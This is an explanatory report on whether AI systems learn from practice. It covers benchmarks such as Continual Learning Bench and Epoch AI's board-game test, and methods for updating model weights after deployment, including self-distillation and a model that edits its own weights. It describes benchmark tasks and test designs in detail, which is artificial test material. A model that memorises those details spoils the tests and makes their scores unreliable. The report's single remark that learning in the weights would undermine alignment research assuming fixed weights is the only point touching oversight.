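Some current AI systems get better with practice, but the gains are uneven and mostly recent. None of the systems described here changed its weights. In tests from June 2026, the best system made about a quarter of the improvement it could have made, and on some tasks many systems did worse with their experience than without it. In July, leading models did not improve over 30 plays of a long board game, but by early December a few were learning from practice almost as much as people.

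### Six tasks with a hidden pattern

*Continual Learning Bench* has six tasks, each a series of related jobs with a hidden pattern. Two or three experts in each task's field checked that the work was realistic and that remembering earlier jobs would help. Unlike the repeated banking tasks in the July experiment, the jobs in a series differ, so an agent usually can't succeed by remembering an old answer.

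Of the 12 systems in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history in the context window had the highest gain. The table gives its results. Headroom is the most a system could have gained.

| Task | Jobs | What the agent has to discover | Share of headroom gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales forecasting | 12 | How demand for different kinds of furniture grows in three cities | 71% |
| Database questions | 40 | What the obscure table and column names mean, and which prices are in cents | 25% |
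| Radio monitoring | 90 | Which channels have a transmitter, including those that are silent at the moment | 24% |
| Software repair | 19 | How two code libraries are organised | 23% |
| Disease survival | 20 | Which traits predict survival across five differently biased studies | 7% |
| Poker | 120 | Each opponent's fixed style of play | 3% |

These percentages average 25.4%, the study's headline figure. Almost half of that comes from sales forecasting, and the other five tasks average only about 16%.

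Even a perfect learner would score below 100%. Full marks on the database task require answering all 40 questions without a single exploratory query, but an agent that knew every table by heart would still need a query to count something in one. In radio monitoring, full marks require listing all 13 channels from the first scan, although most of them are almost silent for the first 30 scans. The researchers say that many of the tasks have no clearly defined best way to learn, so it is hard to say how far 25.4% is from the best possible score.

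### Sales forecasts and survival estimates

Sales forecasting produced the clearest learning. The agent works for a fictional furniture retailer with shops in San Francisco, New York and Chicago. Each year it receives the past year's sales from only one shop. It then forecasts demand for 75 combinations of product, city and year, including cities whose sales it can't currently see. The score is

1 − (sum of the errors ÷ sum of the actual sales).

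If the agent predicts sales of 90 and 60, and the actual figures are 100 and 50, the errors add up to 20 out of total sales of 150, so the score is about 0.87. Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.83 over the 12 years with its history and 0.43 without it. Its scores had risen by the third year, roughly when it had seen sales from every shop, and they stayed high.

Some of this gain probably came from having more data. The retailer deletes its old sales files, so an agent with no memory has to estimate long-term growth from one shop's sales in one year, which any statistician would struggle to do. But the agent with memory still had to recognise that the earlier figures were useful and combine them sensibly, and those skills are a large part of what a human forecaster gains from experience.

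In the disease task, agents learned almost nothing. They received data from five studies of a fictional illness and had to estimate the survival of 36 groups of patients after 12, 24 and 36 months. Each study measured only some of the relevant traits, used its own column names, and recruited an unrepresentative sample, such as hospital patients or unusually healthy volunteers. A good learner would combine the studies and correct for these biases.

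Seven of the 12 systems did worse on this task with their experience than without it. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the lowest final score of all, but it showed the largest gain because it had done even worse without its notes. According to *Continual Learning Bench*, no system found the underlying pattern, and spurious correlations seem to have misled them. The experts thought the pattern was learnable, but they were reviewing the task's specification, so their opinion is weaker evidence than a good score from a human epidemiologist would be.

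One agent's learning failed because it did not recognise when to use the information it had saved. Earlier datasets had included traits such as family history and a protein level, which the 15th lacked. The agent decided that 28 of the 36 groups "don't apply here" and submitted the same three survival figures for all of them. It earned almost nothing, although its notes held relevant evidence from the earlier studies.

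Feedback may explain part of the difference between the two tasks. The sales agent gets a score after every forecast, while the disease agent never finds out how accurate it was. But feedback doesn't guarantee learning. In poker, the agent sees the result of every hand and its opponents follow fixed rules, such as calling every bet, but five of the 12 systems won less with their experience than without it. Luck probably makes it hard to tell whether a change of strategy has helped.

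### Whole histories, notes and memory tools

The study also compared ways of storing experience. Besides whole histories, notepads and the memory tool Mem0, it tested ACE, which updates a playbook of lessons after each job. OpenAI's and Anthropic's coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, keep one long conversation and compact it when it grows too large. The table shows how much of its headroom each combination gained.

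| What the agent used | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history | 20.1% | 25.4% | 6.2% |
| Mem0 | 20.2% | – | – |
| Codex or Claude Code | 14.6% | 23.9% | – |
| ACE | 8.6% | – | – |
| Notepad | 7.8% | 18.2% | 9.4% |

The researchers conclude that keeping the whole history works better than dedicated memory systems, and most of their results support this. ACE gained less than half as much as the whole history and cost $62.80 per full run, compared with $18.40. Notepads did worse than the whole history with two of the three models, but slightly better with Gemini 3.1 Pro. With GPT-5.4, Mem0 gained as much as the whole history, although its final scores were lower. The margin of error for GPT-5.4 with its whole history was about nine percentage points either way, so the exact ranking is uncertain.

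The best method also varied by task. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad scored highest in sales forecasting. In poker, though, it won about 1.0 big blinds per hand (a big blind is a compulsory bet, here worth 10 chips), compared with 2.6 without any experience. It had apparently learned something harmful from its notes. Claude Code did best on the database questions, averaging 0.55 out of 1, compared with 0.21 without experience.

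An agent that keeps its full history doesn't have to decide in advance what will matter, but the history has to fit in the context window. These series were short, with between 12 and 120 jobs. The results therefore show that memory tools still performed worse than keeping the full history in context on short series, but not which method would work best over a year.

The study also didn't test any method that updates a model's weights. The models it tested came out no later than April 2026, so by December there were much stronger ones.

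### Clinging to old beliefs, and dropping them too fast

Halfway through the database task, after question 20, the database changes in four ways. One table gets the suffix "_legacy" and loses some of its rows, and a new table replaces it. Electronics products get a second price column with updated prices, while the old column remains. Some review dates move into separate year and month columns, and 30% of the original dates disappear. A new column for verified purchases has values in only 70% of its rows.

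Most of these changes are dangerous because the old queries still work. An agent that looks up a price the way it learned earlier gets an outdated price and no error message. *Continual Learning Bench* reports that agents often kept early, incorrect beliefs even when feedback showed that their answers were wrong.

Agents also made the opposite mistake and read too much into a single score. In one run of the sales task, an agent scored 0.945 and decided it had overestimated demand for beds in New York, so it cut its forecast to about 228 a year for the next five years. When its score slipped to 0.936, it decided it had underestimated demand for the same beds, and its next forecast rose from 321 in the first year to 580 in the fifth. Each score covered 75 predictions, so the agent couldn't tell from it whether the beds were the problem. A more careful forecaster would have relied on several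 years of New York sales and largely ignored such a small change in the score.

### An obscure board game

Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* tests practice on a longer and more complicated activity, the board game Earthborne Rangers. The player explores a wilderness, overcomes obstacles and completes missions. Epoch AI chose the game because it is obscure, so models are unlikely to have memorised it, and because it relies on cards and needs very little spatial reasoning. The test covers the first five days of the game's story, which take an experienced person two to four hours to play. A player can achieve up to 21 objectives in those five days. The agent gets the rules, a map and a way to look up cards, but it has to discover the objectives itself.

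Playing the game well depends largely on managing fatigue. Before each play, the player builds a deck of 24 cards. Each point of fatigue removes a card, and the day ends when the deck is empty, so careless play leaves less time for missions. According to Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), an expert takes about 0.6 points of fatigue per round and gets about 15 rounds in a day. A player who plays at random takes 3.5 points per round and gets about five rounds. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 took 2.1 points per round and got fewer than eight.

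The same report, from 1 July 2026, found almost no learning. GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro played up to 30 times each. The researchers told them that only the last fifth of their plays would count, and encouraged them to take notes and learn from their mistakes. The models' scores still stayed roughly flat and far below the 20 objectives of an experienced player.

The models also made poor use of their practice. The strongest decks can achieve perhaps twice as much as the weakest, so a sensible player would try many of them while the score doesn't matter. The older GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.1 each tried four to five times as many decks as Opus 4.8. Gemini 3.1 Pro ended plays 21 to 24 as quickly as possible to reach the plays that counted.

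To test whether bad notes were the problem, the researchers gave the models a guide written with an experienced player's advice. It raised their scores by only 2 to 3.5 objectives. A later guide with step-by-step instructions helped more. So in July, the models had trouble both writing useful notes and turning general advice into better moves.

An experiment with different games found a similar weakness. *Guo ら* (Fukai, 2026), a Japanese digest of an August preprint by Guo and colleagues, reports that 32 students played 709 matches of three competitive games. The researchers measured how each player chose moves, because two players can win equally often while playing quite differently. With practice, most students shifted from taking the biggest immediate gain to looking further ahead, and 29 of the 32 improved on measures designed for each game. Four AI agents designed to improve themselves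 took the same test, but their improvements were brief and patchy. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the agents' inability to turn their reflections on their play into reusable changes in behaviour.

### A good player or a good learner?

In July, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 scored higher than GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 had, but only because they started at a higher level. To separate starting skill from the effect of practice, Epoch AI added a control on 27 July. In a full run, a model plays the game ten times. The first eight plays are for practice, and its score is the better of the last two. In the control, the same model plays only twice and is told at the start that both plays count. The learning score is the full run's score minus the control's score.

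The learning score is the number of objectives a model achieves after practice minus the number it achieves in the control. A model that achieves 15 in both conditions plays well but has a learning score of zero, while a weaker player that rises from 6 to 10 has a learning score of 4.

The control still allows some learning, because a model can learn from its first play and do better in its second. The learning score therefore measures the benefit of eight extra plays, which could be smaller than the total benefit of experience.

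Software settings can matter as much as practice. Each model's history grows so long that the software has to compact it several times per play. When the software did this at 250,000 tokens instead of near the context window's limit, GPT-5.5's score rose by 13.3 percentage points, or almost three objectives, but Claude Fable 5's score fell by 11.9 points. The researchers have since used a higher threshold for the Fable models and 250,000 tokens for the rest.

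At the end of July, learning scores were either negative or too close to zero to distinguish from chance. By October, several leading models had learning scores of two to three objectives, and Claude Opus 5.5 gained five in one experimental setting. Epoch AI links the change to better notes, because it saw more capable models write more useful notes and get higher learning scores. A gain of five objectives is substantial for eight plays, since it is almost a quarter of the possible total. But it is the best result from several combinations of model and setting, so it may be partly due to luck.

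### GPT-6 Astra and the banned card

GPT-6 Astra's arrival in September caused a different problem. Astra got a perfect score in over half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, according to Epoch AI's page listing Benjamin Ou's reports. The card let it avoid much of the game's difficulty, including managing fatigue and traveling efficiently. Earlier models had used the same card without discovering its full potential.

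On 22 September the researchers banned the card, removing it from the game and all the reference material. They agreed the strategy was legitimate, and their best human player had used it too. But they wanted to measure a broad ability to learn the game, and one trick had become enough to win. The scores of several other leading models did not change significantly without the card.

Banning the card makes later results more informative, because a model that knows one trick from the start has little left to learn. A perfect score also doesn't show how Astra discovered the card's power. It might have worked it out over several practice plays, or noticed it in the card list before playing at all. Only the former would be improvement through practice, and the learning score is meant to distinguish the two. Still, discovering that a neglected card solves most of your problems is the kind of thing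 a good learner does, and changing the rules after a model has beaten the test is awkward.

### Thirteen human players

From 15 July to 15 August 2026, Epoch AI ran the same test with people. The benchmark's creators recruited 15 participants through their personal and professional networks, and 13 stayed to the end. Participants' experience with games, and with this one in particular, varied. They earned $30 an hour for up to 60 hours, with a 25% bonus for a score of at least 10 and a 50% bonus for at least 15.

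The participants played on a text-based website built on the same game engine that the models used. They got almost the same information as the models, and the researchers strongly discouraged them from looking for help online. Like the models, they had ten plays, and their score was the better of the last two. Because ten plays took so long, they could stop early if they announced in advance that their next two plays would count. They had to announce it in advance so that no one could wait for a lucky result and then stop.

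The best human score so far is a perfect 21. After Astra's release, the researchers reported that leading models scored above the median person on average and occasionally matched the best. But the people tested were 13 acquaintances of the researchers, a small and unusual group, so scoring above their median doesn't mean a model would outscore most people.

Comparing how much people and models learned is even harder. A person can't forget the game and take the control test, so the researchers subtracted the better of each person's first two scores from the better of the last two. People knew that their first plays didn't count, so they may have experimented more and scored lower, which would exaggerate their learning, though records of the games suggest they made an honest effort from the start. The human figure could also be too low, because anyone who already knew the game had less left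 to learn.

### The audit

Epoch AI also paid an independent organisation, Generality Labs, to audit the benchmark in July. According to Epoch, the auditors thought it was an excellent test of game playing but had doubts about it as a test of continual learning. They concluded that it "may measure continual learning", but that its design kept models from showing their full ability. They also found a bug in the game engine, which the researchers fixed on 27 August.

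| What the auditors suggested | What the researchers did |
|---|---|
| Test models without notes or without compaction, to isolate their effects | Added the two-play control, because models could hardly finish a play without compaction |
| Make models reorganise their notes regularly, since the notes contained contradictions and trivial anecdotes | Declined, because they want to measure whether models organise notes by themselves |
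| Allow many more plays | Tried 18, found little benefit for the cost, and returned to ten |
| Warn models before compaction and schedule it between plays | Declined, because coping with compaction is part of the test |
| Use one compaction method for all models | Declined, because users would normally have each developer's own method |

The two sides largely disagree about what the test is for. The auditors wanted to know how well models can learn under good conditions, while the researchers wanted to know how well a model and its usual software learn with little help, which is closer to what a customer would experience. The researchers accept that the benchmark probably doesn't measure the most that models can learn. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a model can't learn from practice, while a high score is fairly good evidence that it can.

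The researchers only partly answer the first suggestion. Their two-play control shows that longer practice helps, but not whether this is because of the notes, the compacted history or both. They could have tested this without turning off compaction, by deleting a model's notes before the scored plays but keeping its compacted history. A large drop in score would show that the notes mattered.

### The newest results

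Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* identifies Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten plays. The result is probably from late November or early December, because Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) reported Neon's release on 18 November. Opus 5.5 had already gained five objectives, but in one experimental setting that may not have been the standard one, which may be why it isn't counted as the first.

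This is a rapid change from the flat scores of July, and it weakens the claim that models with fixed weights can't learn a complicated activity while doing it. It doesn't show that developers have solved the problem in general. When the benchmark launched, Epoch AI thought that focused training could plausibly improve performance at this game and similar ones, and that AI companies had not made it a priority. If a developer had since trained a model on the game itself, the model should also do well in the control, which would leave less room for a high learning score. But as with ARC-AGI-3, training on many similar games could make a model really able to learn, but only in games.

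*EdgeBench*, from ByteDance Seed, the Chinese technology company's AI research group, reports steady improvement on a wider range of long tasks. As agents spent longer interacting with their environments, their average performance followed a log-sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that eventually levels off. The curve fit the data almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.998 out of a possible 1. However, an average can be smooth even if individual agents improve in sudden jumps. Across generations of models, the speed of learning appeared to double about every three months.

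If that rate held for a year, agents would learn 16 times as fast. But an agent that works for longer also has more time to search for a good answer, so its score can rise even if it learns nothing useful for the next attempt. To separate learning from search, researchers could use the same kind of control as in the grid world and let a copy of the agent continue the unfinished work without its memory. If the copy improved as quickly as an agent with its memory intact, the extra time would explain the curve better than learning.

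## Can a deployed model store what it learns in its weights?

Researchers can add knowledge and skills to the weights of a finished model, and several methods published since October 2025 cause much less forgetting than ordinary fine-tuning. But the experiments were short, the largest model had 27 billion weights, and people usually chose what the model should learn. This makes it hard to tell how close these methods are to lifelong learning in everyday use.

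### Why move knowledge out of the context?

A model that relies on notes has to process them again for every conversation. If a firm's rules fill 20,000 tokens and its assistant handles 1,000 conversations a day, the model processes 20 million tokens of rules daily. Providers can reduce this computation by saving the processed text, but the rules still take up room in the context window, which knowledge stored in the weights does not.

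Notes also seem better suited to facts than to skills. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) accept that search is the natural way to supply facts today, but they doubt that it would work as well for reasoning or programming, where it is hard to know what to look up. For example, a file of a hundred bug reports may not give a model the sense of where to look for bugs that a programmer gains from fixing a hundred of them.

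The essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* suggests a more ambitious reason, which is that learning in context probably recombines ideas a model already has, while changes to the weights could form new ones. This is a conjecture, and the ARC-AGI-3 results show that models can do a great deal without changing their weights.

Updating a model's weights separately for each user takes a lot of storage and computation. At two bytes per weight, a model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes. Separate copies for 10,000 users would need 160 terabytes, while 50 kilobytes of notes for each user would need only half a gigabyte. Running the copies is a bigger problem than storing them. Servers are efficient largely because they process many users' requests together with one shared set of weights, and *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* points out that personal weights would prevent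 this. Calculating the updates also takes extra memory and computation.

Developers can reduce the cost by changing only a small part of the network for each user, or by sharing one updated model among many users. According to the essay, companies are likely to be early customers. A firm that pays a senior engineer over $200,000 a year might well pay for its own version of a model, trained on its code and internal documents.

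### A model that teaches itself from demonstrations

Distillation trains one network, the student, to imitate the output of another, the teacher. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) use the same model in both roles. The teacher receives a question and an expert's answer, while the student receives only the question.

In the refund example, the student would first write its own reply to a customer. At each token, the training program compares the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to every possible next token. It then adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's. After enough of this, the student should reply as if it had seen the expert's answer. The loss is

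L(θ) = D(π_θ(· | x) ‖ π(· | x, c)),

where x is the question, c is the expert's demonstration, and π gives the model's probabilities for its output. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is zero when they match. Suppose the student gives "approve" a probability of 0.8 and "refuse" 0.2, while the teacher gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The divergence is 0.8 × ln(0.8 ÷ 0.1) + 0.2 × ln(0.2 ÷ 0.9), or about 1.36. If training moves the student to 0.2 and 0.8, it falls to about 0.04. In practice, Shenfeld and colleagues got their best results with the two sets of probabilities swapped in the formula, and they let the teacher's weights slowly follow the student's.

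Ordinary fine-tuning makes a model imitate the expert's exact words, which may be very unlike its own. Self-distillation corrects the model's own answers, so it can teach the same skill with a smaller change in behaviour. The teacher is the same model given demonstrations. On a tool-use task, ordinary fine-tuning caused Qwen2.5-7B to diverge from the original model by 1.26 units, while the teacher diverged by only 0.68. The teacher solved every example, compared with 42% for the model without demonstrations. Each demonstration contained a correct answer, which makes the teacher's score less impressive, but the researchers checked 50 of its explanations and found them all sound.

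In the main experiment, from January 2026, the same 7-billion-weight model learned three skills in a row: answering chemistry questions, using software tools and answering medical questions. It improved at each skill and kept the earlier ones when trained with self-distillation, but with ordinary fine-tuning its performance on a skill dropped as soon as training moved to the next.

A second experiment tested the model on new facts. The researchers collected Wikipedia articles about natural disasters that happened in 2025, after the model's training data ended, and generated questions and answers about them. Some test questions were indirect, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year.

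| Method | Every detail correct | Indirect questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0% | 0% |
| Further training on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| Search that always finds the right article | 91% | 100% |

The results on the indirect questions suggest that the model could use the facts and not just repeat them. But perfect search did slightly better, so the experiment gives a company that only needs facts little reason to prefer weights to documents. Training on the articles themselves taught the model very little, and someone had to turn them into suitable lessons.

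Self-distillation took about 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning and four times as long. It did not eliminate forgetting, and it needs expert demonstrations, which a deployed assistant rarely gets. Student models also sometimes began answers with "Based on the text..." when there was no text, because they had copied the phrase from the teacher model.

Self-distillation has had mixed results in models that reason in writing before they answer. Shenfeld and colleagues used it to raise the accuracy of Olmo-3-7B-Think on medical questions from 31.2% to 43.7%, while ordinary fine-tuning lowered it to 23.5%. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (July 2026) examines how self-distillation fails in such models.

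### Changing a few hundred memory slots

Elastic weight consolidation, the older remedy for forgetting, makes important weights harder to change. Lin and colleagues instead update only a tiny part of the network. They replace one layer with a pool of a million memory slots, and the network uses only a few of them for each token. Each slot has a key, which determines when the network uses the slot, and a value, which affects the output.

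Some slots help with almost everything, including grammar, so changing them would cause widespread damage. To avoid this, the training program looks for slots that the new material uses often and ordinary text uses rarely. It gives each slot the score

(slot's share of all uses in the new batch) × log[ ÷ (background batches that use the slot + 1)].

The background consists of 1,000 batches of general web text. Suppose one slot accounts for 1% of the uses in the new batch and appears in 900 background batches, while another accounts for 0.5% and appears in only nine. The second slot's score is about 22 times as high, although the new batch uses it half as often. The program then trains only the values of the highest-scoring slots to predict the new text.

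In the main test, from October 2025, a model with 1.3 billion weights learned 1,000 trivia facts one at a time. The researchers filled each batch with rewordings of a single fact and changed at most 500 slots per update. The model's score on unrelated questions fell by 11%, compared with 89% after ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights and 71% after LoRA, a popular method that trains a small set of added weights. The new method learned the trivia at least as well as the other two.

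The model forgot more when the researchers picked slots only by how often the new material used them. They trained each method with the algorithm that worked best for it, so the new method used a different algorithm from the other two. When all three used the same algorithm, the new method still forgot less, but by a smaller margin.

A thousand facts is not many for a lifetime. At 500 slots per fact, 2,000 facts would use up the whole pool if no two shared a slot. Sharing may do little harm, since a network can spread many facts over the same weights, but finding out would require a much longer series.

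Most existing models also lack such a pool. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (April 2026) adds memory layers to pretrained models. It reports fast learning with little forgetting, but finds that the balance between learning and retention depends on the task.

### Fast layers, slow layers and sleep

A standard transformer adapts to its context with every token, but its weights don't change during use. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding speeds between these two with a chain of blocks that update their weights at different intervals. One block might update every 1,000 tokens and the next every 10,000. Blocks that update more often adapt faster but overwrite what they have learned sooner. The paper calls a network built this way Hope.

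The slow block doesn't automatically preserve what the fast one is about to lose. Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Need Sleep*, therefore add a consolidation phase, during which the model takes in no new outside data. It has three steps:

1. The program calculates the fast block's next update but does not apply it yet.
2. It adds a small group of weights to the slower block and trains only these, so that the model with the update will still answer as the model without it does.
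3. It applies the update and clears any extra weights that earlier phases had added to the fast block.

The second step is another form of self-distillation. The model learns from text it generates itself, and the updated model is also rewarded for continuing that text with similar meaning and wording.

In the "dreaming" phase that follows, the model writes practice texts about what it has recently learned, and the program fine-tunes a separate copy of the model on each promising text. If a copy does better on a test, the text it was trained on gets a reward of 1; otherwise it gets 0. Further training then makes the model more likely to write useful texts. This builds on SEAL, an earlier method in which a model also writes its own training material.

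In the main test of the whole system, models answered questions about Wikipedia passages they could no longer see. After one passage, the original model answered 31.9% correctly, SEAL 46.7%, and the best version of the new system 48.9%. Without dreaming, the new system reached only 35.7%. After 200 passages, the new system scored 46.2% and SEAL 43.2%. Most of the improvement therefore came from good practice texts, an idea the system largely shares with SEAL. Using four memory speeds instead of two added less than two percentage points in either case.

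A translation test gives better evidence for the different speeds. Models learned Manchu and Kalamang, two languages new to them, one after the other. A model that relied only on its context lost much of its ability to translate when it learned both. Hope lost less with each added stage of consolidation, and with three stages it did almost as well as when it learned each language separately.

The method still depends on an outside test to reward the useful dreams. Wikipedia passages come with questions and known answers that can serve as this test, but a firm's new refund rule does not. Each consolidation also uses up some spare weights in the slower block, and the experiments do not show what would happen after years of consolidation.

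### A model that edits its own weights

In the most unusual method, a model edits its own weights without using gradients. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.5-27B access to its weights, its graded answers to practice mathematics problems, and a program for changing the weights. The model could examine the signals inside its layers and run itself up to 20 times. It then wrote code to make an edit, and compared the edited and unedited versions on the same problems.

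That comparison is the learning signal. In the sessions with the largest gains, the researchers' software also tested each finished edit on reserved problems before the model decided whether to submit it. Across eight such sessions, the model submitted three edits and withdrew five times.

The best edit, reported on 19 November 2026, raised accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8% on 490 problems the model had not seen, with eight answers to each, which is the 6.6-point gain in the paper's summary. Another edit raised accuracy by 4.0 points, and the third had no clear effect.

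The gain almost certainly came from repairing a fault rather than adding knowledge. The original model often found the answer to a problem but couldn't stop writing, and in one case it repeated the same sentence 549 times. An answer that reached the limit of 16,384 tokens counted as wrong. The best edit reduced the share of such answers by 7.5 points, from 33.6% to 26.1%, which is enough to explain the whole gain. These totals don't prove that the answers that stopped reaching the limit are the ones that became correct. But the edit could have stored hardly any new mathematics, because it only added 0.5 to one type of setting in 48 layers. By the model's own account, this made the layers' memory of earlier text fade faster.

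The paper's other main result was also a repair. The researchers overwrote a small part of the weights in a copy of the model with random numbers, and the damaged copy solved none of 200 text problems. The undamaged model found the faulty layer and limited its extreme values. The copy then solved 33.0% of the problems, compared with 58.5% for the original, and it recovered even better on image problems.

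Each of the eight sessions started from the original weights, and a submitted edit replaced the one before. The model therefore didn't build each edit on the last, though Fan and colleagues' statement that its accuracy "only rises" over the sessions could suggest that it did. The experiment shows that a model can diagnose and correct a problem in itself within a few hours on a single GPU, but not that it can accumulate knowledge in this way.

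### Eight methods on one model

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (July 2026) tested eight methods on Qwen3-8B with written reasoning turned off. Using one model made the results easier to compare than those from separate papers that use different models and tasks.

| Method | What changes | What it learns from |
|---|---|---|
| GEPA | The instructions in the prompt | Scores on sample problems |
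| ACE | A written playbook | Earlier attempts |
| Fine-tuning | All the weights | Correct answers |
| Self-distillation (adapted) | All the weights | New examples and the model's previous version |
| GRPO | All the weights | Rewards for several attempts at each problem |
| SDPO (adapted) | All the weights | Pairs of better and worse attempts |
| Cartridges | A small trained store that the model reads like a prompt | Generated questions about the material |
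| In-place TTT | Some weights, with a reset after each input | The input itself |

In the first experiment, the model learned to use software tools, then to answer questions about finance, then about biology, with 500 examples of each. GEPA's finance score rose by almost 40 points during the finance stage but lost nearly all of that gain after the biology stage. Adapted self-distillation was the only method that ended with all three scores at or above their starting levels. SDPO also kept much of what it learned. The two compression methods, Cartridges and In-place TTT, showed no steady improvement.

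GEPA's losses would be easier to reverse than damage to weights. A firm could save the finance instructions and reload them for the next financial question, provided it had a way to identify the task. Each task also required its own answer format, and a correct answer in the wrong format scored zero, so some of the apparent forgetting may have been formatting errors.

The second experiment used the four monthly copies of Wikipedia. At each of three stages, the methods received 500 facts that had changed. The researchers then tested them on 50 changed facts and 50 unchanged ones. GEPA learned the changed facts best, but its score on the unchanged ones fell from 0.32 to 0.26. Adapted self-distillation did poorly on the changed facts, and its score on the unchanged ones fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. GRPO, the main reinforcement learning method, learned some of the changed facts without a similar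 drop on the unchanged ones.

These differences are less secure than they look. GRPO's average gain was only 1.6 points, which is less than one question in 50. Many of the "changed facts" also differed only in formatting. When the researchers removed these and gave partial credit for partly correct answers, most of the damage to unchanged facts disappeared. Self-distillation still failed to learn the changes, while GRPO and SDPO both reached about 0.22 on the last set, up from 0.17 in SDPO's case. So the cleaned test supports the claim that self-distillation fails to learn changed facts, but gives little evidence that it corrupts unchanged ones.

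The adaptation may explain some of this resistance. Shenfeld and colleagues gave the teacher a demonstration of the right answer. This experiment instead used the model from the previous stage as the teacher, which would pull the student back towards outdated information. The experiment is therefore a poor guide to how the original method would handle a higher refund limit.

Reinforcement learning did badly when its rewards were unreliable. In a third experiment, the model read companies' annual reports and predicted whether their shares would rise or fall over the next 30 days. Reports contain little information about this, so whether a prediction turns out right often has little to do with how sensible it was. GRPO got worse on both past and future years, presumably because it reinforced lucky guesses. Self-distillation's accuracy on future years rose from near 50% to about 62%. But the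 data covered only 2015 to 2020, with 50 test reports per year, so the last of these scores must be based on very few reports.

Written guidance helped more when the work stayed similar. In tests on a copy of Gmail, an ACE playbook raised the success rate of a larger model, Qwen-32B, from 32.4% to 46.5% on jobs with three linked steps. A firm could reasonably use written guidance for frequent changes within a familiar job and train the weights for lasting skills, but no experiment here tested that combination.

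### Would larger models do better?

According to the July comparison, its ranking might change with larger models or with written reasoning, and other results suggest it would. Self-distillation relies on the model's ability to learn from a demonstration in its context. On chemistry questions, a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion weights did worse with self-distillation than with ordinary fine-tuning. With self-distillation, the 7-billion-weight version did four points better than with fine-tuning, and the 14-billion-weight version did seven points better.

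The results of self-editing varied even more with model size. In the experiments by Fan and colleagues, the 2-billion-weight model made no edits, the 4-billion one broke itself and withdrew its changes, and the 9-billion one submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. Only the 27-billion one succeeded. Testing only a model the size of Qwen3-8B would have made the method look useless.

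Both results come from a single family of models, and neither trend has to continue. Larger models may also gain more from notes, as the recent board-game results suggest, so weight updates would not necessarily outperform notes. Larger models are also more expensive to update for each user. Frontier models seem likely to do better with some of these methods than small models do, but the results don't show how much better, or which method would work best.

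### How close is weight-based lifelong learning?

*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that weight-based learning may be closer than most people assume, mainly citing Hope and Titans, the earlier design whose memory network changes as it processes input. The essay predicts that such techniques will appear in frontier models before long and says several labs are probably already working on them. It adds that such learning would undermine the assumption in some alignment research that a model's weights stay fixed.

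The essay also says it is unclear whether the techniques will scale. The largest model researchers had trained from scratch with the Hope design had 1.3 billion weights. But there are other reasons for optimism. According to Shenfeld and colleagues, two other groups developed self-distillation independently at about the same time, which suggests that the idea was not hard to come up with. Self-distillation also requires no new kind of network. If cost is the main obstacle, developers can start with updates that many users share, such as recent news, and leave personal weights for later.

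Patel, Sutton, and Khoja and Hiscott hold different forms of the opposing view, that something fundamental is still missing. Sutton makes the most specific objection, that language models learn from examples people supply, not from the results of their own actions.

Most of the experiments fit Sutton's description. Self-distillation needed expert demonstrations, the memory slots needed reworded facts, and dreaming needed questions with known answers. The self-editing model came closer to learning from its own actions, since it tried changes and measured the results, but it still needed graded problems. A deployed assistant gets corrections, complaints and silence, and has to decide which should permanently change its weights. Shenfeld and colleagues leave learning from ordinary user conversations to future work.

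Researchers may be able to solve this problem without a new theory of learning. A capable model could review a day's conversations, write its own demonstrations, test the update on old cases and reject it if anything got worse. All of these steps exist in some form. But the process would be only as good as the model's judgement about what happened, and the noisy share-price experiment shows how training can reinforce the wrong lesson.

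Transfer is a harder problem for the optimistic view, because the main experiments with these methods mostly measured what a model had learned and forgotten, not whether it learned later skills faster. In a direct test, one copy of a frontier model would receive nightly weight updates from its own work for several months, while another copy would keep only notes. Both would then start an unfamiliar job. If the first copy learned it much faster, that would be strong evidence that storing experience in the weights has a benefit that keeping notes does not.
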